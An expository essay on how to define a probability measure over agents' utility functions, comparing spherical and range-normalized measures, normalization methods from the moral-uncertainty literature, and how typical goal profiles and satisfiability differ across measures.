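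*Periodic Solutions of Hilbert's Fourth Problem* (Álvarez Paiva and Barbosa Gomes, 2018) describes Busemann's way of building many other distances whose shortest paths are straight. In the plane, we assign weights to sets of lines, and the distance between two points is the total weight of the lines that cross the segment between them.

A proposed move from one lottery to another divides the sphere into goals that favour the move and goals that oppose it, separated by a great circle of indifferent goals (or its counterpart in higher dimensions). We can define the distance between two goals as the probability that they disagree about a randomly chosen move. The shortest arc between two goals crosses the great circle only if they disagree about the move, and then only once, so goals along the arc keep any preference the two endpoints share. If the random choice treats all outcomes alike and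 can produce moves in every direction, this distance meets both conditions.

If all directions of moves are equally likely, the probability that two agents disagree about a move is the angle between their goals divided by 180 degrees, which is the round metric again. The agents with (−10, 0, 1, 2) and (10, 0, 1, 2) disagree on about 90% of such moves.

We could also draw two lotteries uniformly at random from the set of all lotteries and consider the move from one to the other. With four outcomes, the set of lotteries is a tetrahedron, and some directions come up more often than others. Moves that shift probability from one outcome to another are 2.8 times as dense as moves that shift it equally from two outcomes to the other two. The resulting distance is not Riemannian, so the theorem doesn't exclude it, and it has a clear meaning in terms of choices between lotteries. To get a measure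 over goals from this distance, we would need a further convention for calculating areas, and that measure need not be uniform on the sphere.

We can't rescue the argument by assuming constant curvature directly. *Projectively flat Finsler 2-spheres of constant curvature* finds a two-parameter family of essentially different Finsler metrics, which measure small steps with more general norms, on the two-dimensional sphere, the space of goals for four outcomes. These metrics all have constant curvature and straight shortest paths, although they need not treat the outcomes alike.

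### Why should equal areas have equal probabilities?

Someone could accept the round metric and still reject the uniform measure. The persuasion story describes how one goal might change into another, but it doesn't determine how likely an agent is to have either goal. To get from distance to degrees of belief, we have to assume that regions of equal area are equally probable. This is the principle of indifference again, with area as the definition of size.

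Rotation invariance is a version of the same assumption. The theorem's second condition concerns only permutations. Together, the two conditions imply that rotations preserve distance, but not that rotations should preserve probability. Permutations map the set of lotteries onto itself, but most rotations don't. With three outcomes, the lotteries form a triangle, and a 30-degree turn about its centre sends the certainty of the first outcome to the point (0.91, 0.33, −0.24), which is not a lottery because its last coordinate is negative. Requiring a measure to be unchanged by such a turn is therefore a further assumption.

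Durand and colleagues want only a "neutral, reference, measure" with which to compare real populations, so that an unusually high density in some region would point to a trend in people's preferences. They say it isn't meant to represent real-life preferences, and that anyone with more information, such as where the candidates stand on a political spectrum, should include it in the model. The theorem supports the measure well as a reference, but predicting that actual agents' goals will be distributed this way would need separate evidence.

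### The measure in voting simulations

Durand extends the theorem to voters who approve of a candidate when the candidate's utility is at least 0. Adding a constant to every utility can now change which candidates a voter approves of, so two lists of utilities are equivalent only if one is a positive multiple of the other, and the sphere gains a dimension. Even after we fix the unit, the same two conditions allow infinitely many metrics, one for each positive value of a parameter ρ. Permutations never turn a constant list into one that sums to zero, so they can't determine how much a voter's general level of approval should count relative to differences between candidates. If ρ is very large, a uniform draw almost always produces a voter who approves of everyone or of no one. If ρ is close to 0, the utilities nearly sum to zero. Durand uses ρ = 1 as an intermediate case.

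Durand's simulations test how often a group of voters can get a result they all prefer by voting insincerely. The standard setting has 33 voters, five candidates and 10,000 random populations. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, and two close variants of it were much harder to manipulate than the other systems. This finding doesn't depend on the uniform measure. Instant-runoff voting uses only rankings, and every symmetric measure without ties makes all rankings equally likely, so drawing voters independently from any such measure would give the same manipulation rate. The measure can matter for range voting, where voters grade each candidate.

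Durand, Mathieu and Noirie (2016) released *SVVAMP*, the software behind these simulations. Its tutorial, *Generators of Profiles*, presents the spherical model as one extension of the Impartial Culture and a "Cubic Uniform" model as another.

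## Do the arguments over range and variance normalization pick out a measure?

Most arguments for and against range and variance normalization come from a debate about how to add utilities. Economists who rank policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences have to add the utilities of different people. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty have to add the values that different moral theories assign to an option, weighted by credence in each theory. Both sums need a common scale. If one normalization were better for adding utilities, that might seem to settle whether we should spread probability evenly over the sphere or over the range-normalized goals.

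### Why sums need a common scale

*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) describes a lottery winner who will give money to a malaria charity or to family. The winner has 40% credence in an impartial theory that values the charity at 1,000 and the family at 10, and 60% credence in a theory that values them at 40 and 60. A popular rule is to multiply each value by the credence in its theory, add the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. The charity has the higher total, 424 to 40.

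Multiplying the second theory's values by 100 doesn't change how it ranks any options or lotteries, but the family then wins 3,604 to 2,800. Any factor above 33 reverses the original recommendation. The decision therefore depends on the factor a that we choose for each theory. Adding a constant b to a theory's values makes no difference, because it changes both totals equally.

If we compare theories by matching them at a point where they seem to agree, the choice of point can determine which theory dominates our decisions. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, compare total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their total wellbeing, with average utilitarianism. If we match the two theories at worlds with one person, the stakes in a world of billions are enormous for the total view and tiny for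 the average view. The total view then determines almost every decision that affects population size, even if we give it little credence. If we match them at worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people instead, the average view determines almost all of these decisions.

### The zero-one rule

Range normalization, also called the zero-one rule, gives each person's worst outcome utility 0 and their best outcome utility 1. In 2000, Ted Lockhart proposed a version for moral theories that rescales every theory to the options in each decision. Relative utilitarianism, its counterpart in economics, ranks outcomes by the sum of people's range-normalized utilities. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) proved that it is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for combining individual preferences over lotteries.

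In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) derive the rule from a theorem by John Harsanyi. If society and every person in it maximize expected utility, and society prefers whatever everyone prefers, then society's utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones, up to a constant. Karni and Weymark add an axiom that makes the weights equal. If moving from one lottery to another benefits one person, harms another equally, and leaves everyone else indifferent, then society must be indifferent too. The weighted benefit and harm must then cancel, so the two people have the same weight.

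This proof measures benefits and harms on the range-normalized scale. If we measured them in standard deviations, the same steps would lead to variance normalization. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their choice of scale is a normative judgment. They also note the drawback that adding an outcome one person likes much more than all the others can change how society ranks two of the old outcomes, because it shrinks the normalized utility differences between that person's other outcomes.

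Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends the zero-one rule without appealing to fairness. If wellbeing is only the satisfaction of preferences, then two people at the bottom of their own rankings must be equally badly off, because neither has any satisfaction to lose, and two people at the top must be equally well off. But Hausman finds these comparisons ethically implausible and concludes that we should reject this view of wellbeing. Weintraub (1996) replies in a critical note that the arguments for the zero-one rule fail, and that the same standard would undermine other plausible views of the good.

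Amartya Sen objected in 1970 that other rules are just as symmetric. For example, we could set the worst outcome to 0 and the sum of all utilities to 1. If the number of outcomes is fixed, this equalizes the distance from the worst outcome to the mean. Andrew Sepielli asked why Lockhart hadn't equalized the distance from the mean to the best outcome instead. These are the two rules that put goals on triangles when there are three outcomes.

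### Six methods and four kinds of theory

MacAskill and colleagues think the choice need not be arbitrary. They judge normalizations by a principle of equal say, on which theories with equal credence should have equal influence on decisions. This is meant to prevent fanaticism. Suppose someone is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism but has a little credence in a view that forbids lying unless the lie saves 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If both theories put the same value on a life, the second determines what they should do in almost every case where a lie would save lives. One could object that some theories have higher stakes than others, and that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly. MacAskill and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare.

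They add three methods to the three above. One equalizes the variance of a theory's values. Another equalizes the mean absolute deviation from the median, the average distance between an option's value and the median. The last equalizes the mean absolute difference, the average distance between the values of two options.

They compare the methods on four kinds of theory. Simple versions with ten options are:

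- Top-heavy: nine options have value 1 and one has value 0.
- Bottom-heavy: one option has value 1 and nine have value 0.
- Bipolar: five options have value 1 and five have value 0.
- Outlier: one option has value 1, one has value 0, and eight have value 0.5.

The table shows the gap between the best and worst options after normalization, as a multiple of the gap for the bipolar theory.

| What the method equalizes | Top-heavy | Bottom-heavy | Bipolar | Outlier |
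|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (range) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best minus mean | 5 | 0.56 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean minus worst | 0.56 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1 | 2.24 |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Mean absolute difference | 2.78 | 2.78 | 1 | 2.78 |

Turning a top-heavy theory upside down gives a bottom-heavy one, so MacAskill and colleagues think the two should have equal gaps. The rules of Sen and Sepielli fail this test, here by a factor of nine. Range normalization passes, but it depends only on the extremes. Of the 45 pairs of options, 25 differ by the full range under the bipolar theory, but only one does under the outlier theory. The bipolar theory therefore has much more influence on a typical choice.

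MacAskill and colleagues use the example of Sophie to illustrate the problem. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose values range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She could save her family by lying to a murderer at her door. Under range normalization, the lie is as wrong on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one, so she shouldn't lie.

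Suppose that a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, and that saving Sophie's family is worth four happy lives. The benefit of lying is then four parts in twenty billion of the utilitarian range, so Sophie should lie only if her credence in the absolutist theory is below about one in five billion.

Variance normalization doesn't automatically solve Sophie's problem. If the absolutist theory forbids half of all options, a lie is two standard deviations worse than a permitted option. With 1% credence in that theory, she should lie only if the standard deviation of the utilitarian values is below about 200 happy lives. That standard deviation depends on how much weight we give to options that affect billions of people. MacAskill and colleagues take these weights from the decision-maker's prior credences about which options she might face.

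### Equal distance from indifference

A theory that gives every option the same value has no influence on the sum. MacAskill and colleagues therefore suggest measuring a theory's influence by the distance from its normalized values to the nearest constant list. The normalization should make this distance the same for every theory. Which normalization does so depends on how we measure distance, as the ice cream function (0, 5, 8) shows.

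| Distance between two lists | Nearest constant | Distance to it | What the method equalizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean (root of the summed squared differences) | 13/3, the mean | 5.72 | Variance |
| Maximum (largest difference) | 4, the midpoint | 4 | Range |
| Summed (total of the absolute differences) | 5, the median | 8 | Mean absolute deviation from the median |

In general, the Euclidean distance is √n times the standard deviation, the maximum distance is half the range, and the summed distance is n times the mean absolute deviation from the median.

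With three outcomes, the summed distance from the median equals the range, because the middle outcome is the median and contributes nothing. The three pairwise differences add up to twice the range. Range, mean absolute deviation and mean absolute difference therefore give the same hexagon, and the six methods produce only four shapes: the hexagon, the circle and the two triangles. With four or more outcomes, all six methods differ.

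MacAskill and colleagues favour the Euclidean distance, but concede that it "is not obviously correct for this space" and that this argument alone doesn't establish variance normalization. The three distances belong to an infinite family, with the maximum and the sum at its two ends. The Euclidean distance is the only one in the family that is unchanged by rotations. All of them are unchanged by permutations of the options, so symmetry between the options doesn't single out the Euclidean distance. It would if we also assumed that distance comes from an inner product, as the theorem about distances between goals does.

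Variance normalization has a simple geometrical meaning. If two theories have equal credence and aren't opposites, their sum is the goal halfway between them on the sphere. This is an attractive compromise for someone who already measures the distance between goals by angle.

### Equal voting power

The second argument uses an idea from voting theory. A voter's power is the probability that her vote decides the election, if all the ways others could vote are equally likely. MacAskill and colleagues ask how likely a tiny increase in credence in a theory is to change the decision.

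Suppose we know nothing about the decision-maker's other credences, so we treat the options' totals as random. We add a tiny credence p in one theory, on which option A is better than option B by d. The choice switches from B to A only if the two were almost tied for first place, with A behind by less than about p × d. For small p, the probability of this is proportional to p × d. If the distribution of totals is symmetric between options, the constant of proportionality is the same for every pair. Summing over pairs then shows that the theory's chance of changing the decision is proportional to the mean absolute difference between its values for the options, so equal voting power requires equalizing this mean difference across theories.

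This version gives a switch that prevents a pinprick the same importance as one that saves a million lives. MacAskill and colleagues think it is more natural to weight each switch by how much better the new option is on the theory, which is again d. Each pair of options then contributes in proportion to d², and the average squared difference between two independently drawn options is twice the variance. Equal voting power therefore requires variance normalization if stakes count and we measure them on the same scale that we use for the decision. MacAskill and colleagues consider this the most natural version of the second argument and the Euclidean distance the most natural version of the first, so they tentatively conclude that variance normalization is best.

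The argument starts by assuming a probability distribution over normalized theories, which generates the random totals. This distribution must be smooth, treat all options alike, have positive density almost everywhere and meet some technical conditions. Many distributions qualify. For example, we can draw a goal from any symmetric measure with a continuous, positive density, and independently draw a scale and shift from a suitably smooth distribution. With three outcomes, the probability that the middle outcome's range-normalized utility m exceeds 0.9 can be close to 0 or close to 1, depending on which measure we choose. Variance normalization equalizes voting power under all of these measures, so the argument gives no reason to prefer one to another.

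### Armstrong's tests and a published reply

Stuart Armstrong worked on these methods with the same three philosophers and reached a less confident conclusion. Armstrong's post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that "in a certain sense, this work failed", because no method was clearly better than the others in every way. Range normalization, the crudest method, had the best formal properties. Armstrong compared five of the methods on three tests.

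| What the method equalizes | Same scale for u and −u | Unaffected by duplicate options | Unaffected by irrelevant observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Best minus mean | No | No | Yes |
| Mean minus worst | No | No | Yes |
| Variance | Yes | No | No |
| Mean absolute difference | Yes | No | No |

The last test concerns policies, which specify what an agent would do in each situation. Suppose an agent will face one of two equally likely situations, each with a choice between two actions. On one theory, only the choice in the first situation matters, and on another, only the choice in the second. Now suppose the agent will also notice in the first situation whether a document is in blue or black ink, with equal probability. This adds policies that act differently depending on the colour. In these policies, good and bad choices can partly cancel out, so if we weight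 all policies equally, the variance of the first theory's values halves, while their range stays the same. Variance normalization then multiplies that theory's influence by √2, although the colour doesn't matter on either theory. Armstrong considers this a serious problem because real situations are full of such details.

Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison: simple theory* turns these tests into axioms and adds others, such as symmetry, which requires that relabelling the agent's strategies make no difference. A commenter objects that strategies have an internal structure that arbitrary relabelling destroys. Another suggestion, in the comments on the first post, is to give a dollar the same value on every theory. Its proponent admits that this can go badly wrong for theories on which money hardly matters.

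Armstrong preferred to equalize the gap between the best policy and a random one. His later post, *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, replaces the random policy with one that picks a theory at random, with probabilities given by our credences, and follows it. This removes the problem of duplicate options but introduces what Armstrong describes as double counting. Suppose we have 90% credence in one theory and 10% in another. One policy is best on the first theory (utility 1) and worst on the second (utility 0), and another policy is the reverse. The random policy is then worth 0.9 on the first theory and 0.1 on the second, which is 0.1 and 0.9 short of the best. Dividing each theory's utilities by its shortfall increases the first theory's advantage from 9:1 to 81:1. The method also makes a theory's scale depend on the other theories under consideration, so it no longer picks one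 utility function to represent each goal.

In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) argues that range and variance normalization can both lead to plans that are worse on every theory. Suppose we have equal credence in two theories, and new evidence will soon raise our credence in one of them to 60%. We will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other. With two options, both normalizations give the theories equally strong preferences, so we follow the favoured theory and take the risky option. But whichever theory is true, the evidence has only a 60% chance of favouring it. So the plan's expected value on either theory is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always choosing the safe option would give 4.

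This happens when we normalize separately for each decision, as Lockhart proposed. MacAskill and colleagues reject that approach, partly because it can recommend B over A, C over B, and A over C. They normalize across all the decisions someone might face, weighted by her prior credences. Gustafsson finds it implausible that past priors should affect what we ought to do now, and cites Pivato's review of the book *Moral Uncertainty* (2021), which objects that this weighting has no independent justification.

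### Equal influence and equal probability

Even if everyone agreed on variance normalization, we still wouldn't know how probable different goals are. A decision-maker maximizes a sum that has two inputs for each theory, a credence and a scale. Sophie's credences are 1% and 99% whether she normalizes the range or the variance. The principle of equal say applies only once we know that two theories have equal credence, and it gives us no reason to think that they do.

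Armstrong's formal set-up starts with a probability measure over the agent's possible goals, which are the points of the sphere plus a point for total indifference. This measure represents the agent's uncertainty about its own goal. Normalization then determines how to combine these goals into one. Since the procedure takes the measure as an input, it can't be our reason for choosing that measure.

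Equal say also doesn't support the premise that equal areas have equal probability, and we would still need that premise to turn a normalization into a measure. Suppose 80% of the agents in a population have bipolar goals. We might decide that range normalization would give these agents too much influence over a collective decision, and use variance normalization to reduce it. This wouldn't change the probability that an agent drawn at random has a bipolar goal, which would still be 80%.

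The debate doesn't even determine which surface to use, because adding a constant to a utility function never affects a decision based on sums. With three outcomes, we get the circle if we set the variance to 1 and the mean to 0. If we keep the variance at 1 but set the worst outcome to 0, we get a closed curve that isn't a circle. Both conventions lead to the same decisions whatever our credences are. But if we spread probability evenly by length, the chance that m exceeds 0.9 is 8.7% on the circle, 7.0% on the other curve, and 10.8% if we set the best outcome to 0 instead.

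All six methods give the same scale to goals with the same utility profile, so they disagree only about goals with different profiles. Armstrong points out that when a case is exactly symmetric between two utility functions, all methods that normalize them individually give the same recommendation. Symmetry under permutations likewise doesn't determine the probabilities of different profiles, but we can't infer how common bipolar goals are from how much influence they should have.

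MacAskill and colleagues also want a theory and its reverse to have the same influence if we give them equal credence. The measure would be unchanged by reversing goals if an agent were as likely to have a goal as its opposite. But that is a claim about which goals agents have, and fairness between theories isn't evidence for it.

Normalization does matter for claims about how strongly random goals favour something on average. Suppose 60% of agents have the bipolar goal from the table and prefer lottery L to lottery M by half their range, while 40% have the outlier goal and prefer M to L by half their range. Most agents prefer L, whichever normalization we use. Under range normalization, L also has the stronger average support, by 0.30 to 0.20. Under variance normalization, the outlier goal's range is 2.24 times as large as the bipolar goal's, so M has the stronger average support, by 0.45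 to 0.30 in units of the bipolar goal's range.

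## What does a typical goal look like under each measure?

Two symmetric measures can differ only in how probable they make each utility profile. If we draw a goal from a symmetric measure and then shuffle its utilities among the outcomes, with all n! permutations equally likely, the shuffled goal has the same distribution as the original, because no single permutation changes the measure and so a random one doesn't either. After the shuffle, it makes no difference which outcome originally had which utility, so we would get the same distribution by drawing only a profile and assigning its values to the outcomes at random.

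*On a representation theorem for finitely exchangeable random vectors* (Janson, Konstantopoulos and Yuan, 2014) uses the same averaging step for any random list whose distribution stays the same when we reorder the entries. *Convex geometry of finite exchangeable laws and de Finetti style representation* (Carlier, Friesecke and Vögler, 2021) describes the result with urns. For goals, we write each utility in the profile on a ball, put the n balls in an urn, and draw one for each outcome without putting any back. Every symmetric measure is a mixture of such urns in exactly one way. If we could observe the goals of many agents drawn from the measure, the frequencies of their profiles would converge to this mixture.

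The easiest way to produce a symmetric measure is to draw each outcome's utility independently from the same distribution. More generally, we could first pick the distribution at random and then draw all the utilities from it. Some symmetric measures can't be produced even this way. Janson and colleagues give the example of a list of utilities that contains the numbers 1 to n in random order. Independent draws from one distribution can't guarantee that each number appears exactly once, because a number that can come up for one outcome can also come up for another.

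The difference almost disappears if we look at only a few outcomes out of many. Janson and colleagues cite a bound by the statisticians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman. It implies that the utilities of any k of n outcomes behave almost like independent draws from a randomly picked distribution. An event's probability differs between the two cases by at most k(k − 1)/n, which is 0.00009 for ten outcomes out of a million.

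### Four distributions and four normalizations

Suppose we draw n utilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. *Chiseling* (2025), a statistics paper on selecting subgroups, explains that once we know the highest value, the others are independent and uniform between 0 and that value. By symmetry, once we know the lowest value, the others are independent and uniform between that value and 1. So if the lowest utility is s and the highest is t, the other n − 2 are independent and uniform between s and t.

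Range normalization replaces each utility x with (x − s)/(t − s), where s is the lowest utility and t is the highest. The other n − 2 utilities are then independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever s and t were. Every ordered pair of outcomes is equally likely to be the worst and the best, so the goals exactly follow the uniform measure after range normalization, for any number of outcomes. For example, the draws (0.31, 0.84, 0.52, 0.67) become (0, 1, 0.40, 0.68), a point on one of the twelve squares for four outcomes.

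Other distributions behave differently. *On a Notion of Outliers Based on Ratios of Order Statistics* (2022) gives the general rule that, given the highest value, the remaining draws follow the original distribution cut off at that value. A normal distribution cut off at both ends still has its hump, so the rescaled utilities between the worst and the best are not uniform.

Independent normal utilities give the uniform measure on the sphere instead. *Limiting Probability Measures* (2019) defines the uniform measure on a sphere this way.

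The two triangles given earlier as alternatives to the hexagon and the circle also come from independent draws. An exponential distribution has density e^(−x) for positive x, so independent exponential utilities have a joint density that depends only on their sum. The distribution is also memoryless, so if we subtract the lowest utility from all of them, the other n − 1 are again independent and exponential. Scaling these n − 1 utilities to a fixed sum makes them uniform over all lists of nonnegative numbers with that sum. This is the measure we get by setting the mean minus the worst to 1 and spreading probability evenly by volume.

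With three outcomes, m is the smaller of two independent exponential draws divided by the larger. It exceeds 0.9 with probability 0.1/1.9, which is the 5.3% found for that triangle. Negating the exponential utilities gives the measure for the other triangle, where the best utility minus the mean is set to 1.

The pattern extends to other ways of measuring the size of a list of numbers. Suppose we raise each number's absolute value to the power p and fix the sum. We can draw a random list of this kind by drawing independent numbers with density proportional to exp(−|x|^p) and rescaling them, as *Generalized Dirichlet distributions on the ball and moments* (2010) explains. If p is 2, the draws are normal. If p is 1, they follow a two-sided exponential distribution, and as p grows, their distribution approaches the uniform one between −1 and 1. In these three cases, the method spreads probability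 evenly by surface area, according to *Sanov-type large deviations and conditional limit theorems for high-dimensional Orlicz balls* (2021). If we spread probability evenly, then what a typical profile looks like depends largely on how we measure size.

### Profiles with many outcomes

With few outcomes, the two uniform measures produce similar goals. For five outcomes, the average profile after range normalization is (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1). If we average the variance-normalized profiles from the sphere and rescale to run from 0 to 1, we get (0, 0.29, 0.5, 0.71, 1), where the second and fourth utilities are a little closer to the middle.

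When there are many outcomes, a typical goal looks different under each measure. By the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem, as a sample of independent draws from a distribution grows, the proportion of draws below each threshold approaches the probability of falling below it, uniformly over all thresholds. One goal's utilities are such a sample, with one draw per outcome. A histogram of its utilities over a million outcomes will therefore almost certainly be close to flat if we drew them from a uniform distribution, and close to a bell curve if we drew them from a normal one.

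A standard inequality implies that, for a million independent draws, there is less than a 1 in 30 million chance that the share of draws below any threshold differs by more than 0.3 percentage points from the probability of a draw falling below it.

If we pick a point uniformly from the sphere, its coordinates look normal when there are many of them, so the bell curve isn't an assumption we add by using normal draws. *Limiting Probability Measures* traces this observation to Henri Poincaré. The coordinates look normal because many normal draws have a mean of almost exactly 0 and a variance of almost exactly 1, so variance normalization barely changes them. Kim and Ramanan (2015), in *A conditional limit theorem for high-dimensional ℓᵖ spheres*, prove a more precise result about how the proportions deviate from their limit. It implies that the probability of any fixed departure from the bell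 shape shrinks exponentially as the number of outcomes grows.

The two uniform measures therefore concentrate on almost entirely different goals. With a million outcomes, almost all goals under the uniform measure on the sphere put more than 90% of outcomes in the middle half of their range, between 0.25 and 0.75 after range normalization. Almost no goals do so under the uniform measure after range normalization. A typical goal has a bell-shaped profile under the first measure, with about 98.5% of its outcomes in the middle half, and a flat profile under the second, with about 50% there. Yet both measures are symmetric, and both make a goal exactly as likely as its opposite.

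### The top tenth of a million outcomes

How many outcomes does a typical agent consider nearly as good as the best? We count an outcome as nearly as good if its range-normalized utility is above 0.9, which puts it in the top tenth of the goal's range.

In a million draws from a uniform distribution on [0, 1], the worst and best are almost exactly 0 and 1. About 10% of the outcomes, or 100,000 give or take 300, are in the top tenth of that range.

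For a normal distribution, we first need to know how far the extremes are from the mean. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates the expected maximum of n draws as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations above the mean, which gives 4.87 for a million draws. A formula in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives an expected range of 9.70, or 4.85 on each side of the mean. Numerical integration gives 4.86.

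The range is then about 9.72 standard deviations, and its top tenth starts at 4.86 − 0.972, or about 3.89, standard deviations above the mean. A normal draw exceeds this with probability about 0.00005, so about 50 outcomes in a million are in the top tenth of the range.

The result is sensitive to the extremes. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* describes a simple upper bound, the square root of 2 ln n, as inaccurate in small samples. Even for a million draws, the bound gives 5.26 instead of 4.86, which would reduce the number of outcomes in the top tenth from 50 to 13. The extremes also vary between goals. The standard deviation of the maximum is about 0.25 by Balakrishnan and colleagues' formula, so goals commonly have as few as 20 or as many as 120 outcomes in their top tenth.

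The expected maximum of n draws from an exponential distribution is the sum of the expected gaps between successive values, starting from zero. The lowest draw averages 1/n. Because the distribution is memoryless, the next gap averages 1/(n − 1), and so on up to a final gap of 1. The total is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n, which is about ln n + 0.577, or 14.4 for a million draws. The top tenth starts at about 12.95, and a draw exceeds this with probability e^(−12.95), or about 2 in a million. In about 23% of these goals, the best outcome is alone in the top tenth.

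Mirroring the exponential distribution puts the best outcome close to 0 and the worst at about −14.4. The top tenth of that range now covers everything above −1.44, which includes 1 − e^(−1.44), or 76%, of the outcomes.

| Distribution of utilities | What the matching normalization sets to 1 | Expected worst and best | Top tenth starts at | Share in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Best minus worst | 0 and 1 | 0.9 | 10% |
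| Normal | Variance | −4.86 and 4.86 | 3.89 | 50 in a million |
| Exponential | Mean minus worst | 0 and 14.4 | 12.95 | 2 in a million |
| Mirrored exponential | Best minus mean | −14.4 and 0 | −1.44 | 76% |

With three outcomes, the same four measures gave chances of 10%, 8.7%, 5.3% and 18.2% that m exceeds 0.9. The gaps widen as we add outcomes because the range of a normal or exponential sample keeps growing, while most of the draws stay where they were. A hundred normal draws have an expected range of about 5.0 standard deviations, according to *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*. The top tenth of that range starts 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, and about 2% of draws exceed that.

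### Are random goals hard to satisfy?

We can use these shares to find how likely a random agent is to get an outcome in its top tenth if what happens is independent of its goal. Under a symmetric measure, every outcome has the same probability of being in the agent's top tenth, and this probability is the average share of outcomes there. It therefore doesn't matter which outcomes are likely to occur. The agent gets an outcome in its top tenth with probability 10% under the uniform measure after range normalization, and less than 1 in 10,000 under the uniform measure on the sphere.

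An agent with some control does better. Suppose it can choose from a set of outcomes fixed without regard to its goal. If 10% of all outcomes are in the top tenth of its utility range, 22 options give it a 90% chance of having at least one of them. If only 50 in a million are, it needs about 45,000 options, and if only two in a million are, about 680,000. If 76% are, two options are more than enough. An agent that can bring about any outcome gets its best one under every measure.

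But a goal can have a small top tenth without being hard to satisfy on average. A bell-shaped profile has as few outcomes in its bottom tenth as in its top tenth, so an agent with such a goal rarely comes close to its best or worst outcome in a world that develops independently of its goal. The average outcome is worth about as much to this agent as an even chance of the best or the worst, and the same is true for an agent with a flat profile. Under the exponential distribution, by contrast, the average outcome has a range-normalized utility of about 0.07, which fits Tarsney's description of an agent that is "hard to please". Under the mirror image of that distribution, the average is about 0.93, which fits his description of "easy to please".

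The top tenth of the range also differs from the top tenth of the ranking, which contains 100,000 of a million outcomes for every goal without ties. An outcome that the agent prefers to exactly 90% of the others has a range-normalized utility of about 0.9 in a flat profile, 0.63 in a bell-shaped one, 0.16 in an exponential one and 0.99 in a mirrored exponential one. Whether such an outcome counts as satisfying the agent depends on a threshold that we have to choose, because the goal determines only the agent's preferences between lotteries. If we set the threshold at 0.5, about half of all outcomes satisfy an agent whose profile is flat or bell-shaped.

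## Does the measure depend on how outcomes are divided and weighted?

A symmetric measure treats all outcomes on a list alike, so the probabilities depend on what we put on the list. Suppose the outcomes are chocolate ice cream, vanilla ice cream and no ice cream. Under any symmetric measure without ties, each is the best outcome with probability 1/3. Now suppose that chocolate comes in a red or blue cup, while vanilla always comes in a white one. If we list the two versions of chocolate separately, there are four outcomes, each best with probability 1/4, so the probability that some version of chocolate is best rises from 1/3 to 1/2. With 100 cup colours for chocolate, it would be 100/102, or about 98%.

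If the agent can't choose the cup, splitting chocolate makes ordering it less likely to be the best option, even though one of its two versions is more likely to be the best outcome. Suppose a fair coin decides the colour, so the utility of ordering chocolate is the average of the utilities of its two versions. Under the uniform measure on the sphere for four outcomes, we can draw the four utilities as independent normals. The average of two has half the variance of one, so it is more likely to fall between the other two utilities. The agent prefers ordering chocolate to both alternatives with probability 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π), or 30.4%, and ranks it between them with probability 39.2%.

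If every outcome came in two equally likely versions, all three would be on a par again. The uniform measure on the sphere for the six versions would then give the uniform measure for the three original outcomes, because the average of two normals is normal. The uniform measure after range normalization doesn't carry over, because the average of two independent uniform utilities isn't uniform. As the number of versions grows, these averages become approximately normal, and the distribution of goals over the three original outcomes approaches the uniform measure on the circle. This favours the sphere, but only if we split all outcomes equally and random agents care about cups as much as flavours.

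### Can we leave out irrelevant details?

Whether the colour of a cup matters depends on the goal, so we can't assume that colour is irrelevant and count red and blue cups as one outcome. An agent who wants chocolate only in a red cup has a valid goal by the definition used so far, but we can't express that goal with the list of three outcomes.

Calling the colour irrelevant means assigning probability 1 to goals under which the two cups have equal utility. No symmetric measure on the longer list does this, because if the two versions of chocolate were certain to have equal utility, symmetry would make every other pair of outcomes certain to have equal utility too, and the agent would be totally indifferent. The reply therefore requires dropping symmetry between the four outcomes and using knowledge of what agents want instead.

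This knowledge can be a matter of degree. Suppose the utilities are normally distributed with equal variances, the utilities of the two versions of chocolate are correlated, and all other pairs are independent.

| Correlation between the two versions | Chance that the best outcome is a version of chocolate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 38% |
| 1 | 33% |

A correlation close to 1 is plausible for people buying ice cream, but it is harder to say which outcomes count as similar for an agent we know nothing about, and affine invariance doesn't help.

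We could try to avoid choosing a level of detail by treating complete possible worlds as the outcomes, an option Broome (1990) considers plausible in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*. But if there were finitely many worlds, the chance that the best one contains chocolate would be the share of worlds that contain it, and that share would depend largely on details hardly anyone cares about, such as the positions of dust particles.

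### Weighting the versions

The same problem arises when people are unsure which moral theory is true and the theories only rank options. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed a version of the Borda rule for this case. Under each theory, an option gets a point for every option it beats, and we weight the points by our credence in the theory. The interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty* quotes his remark that the rule is "extremely sensitive to how one individuates options".

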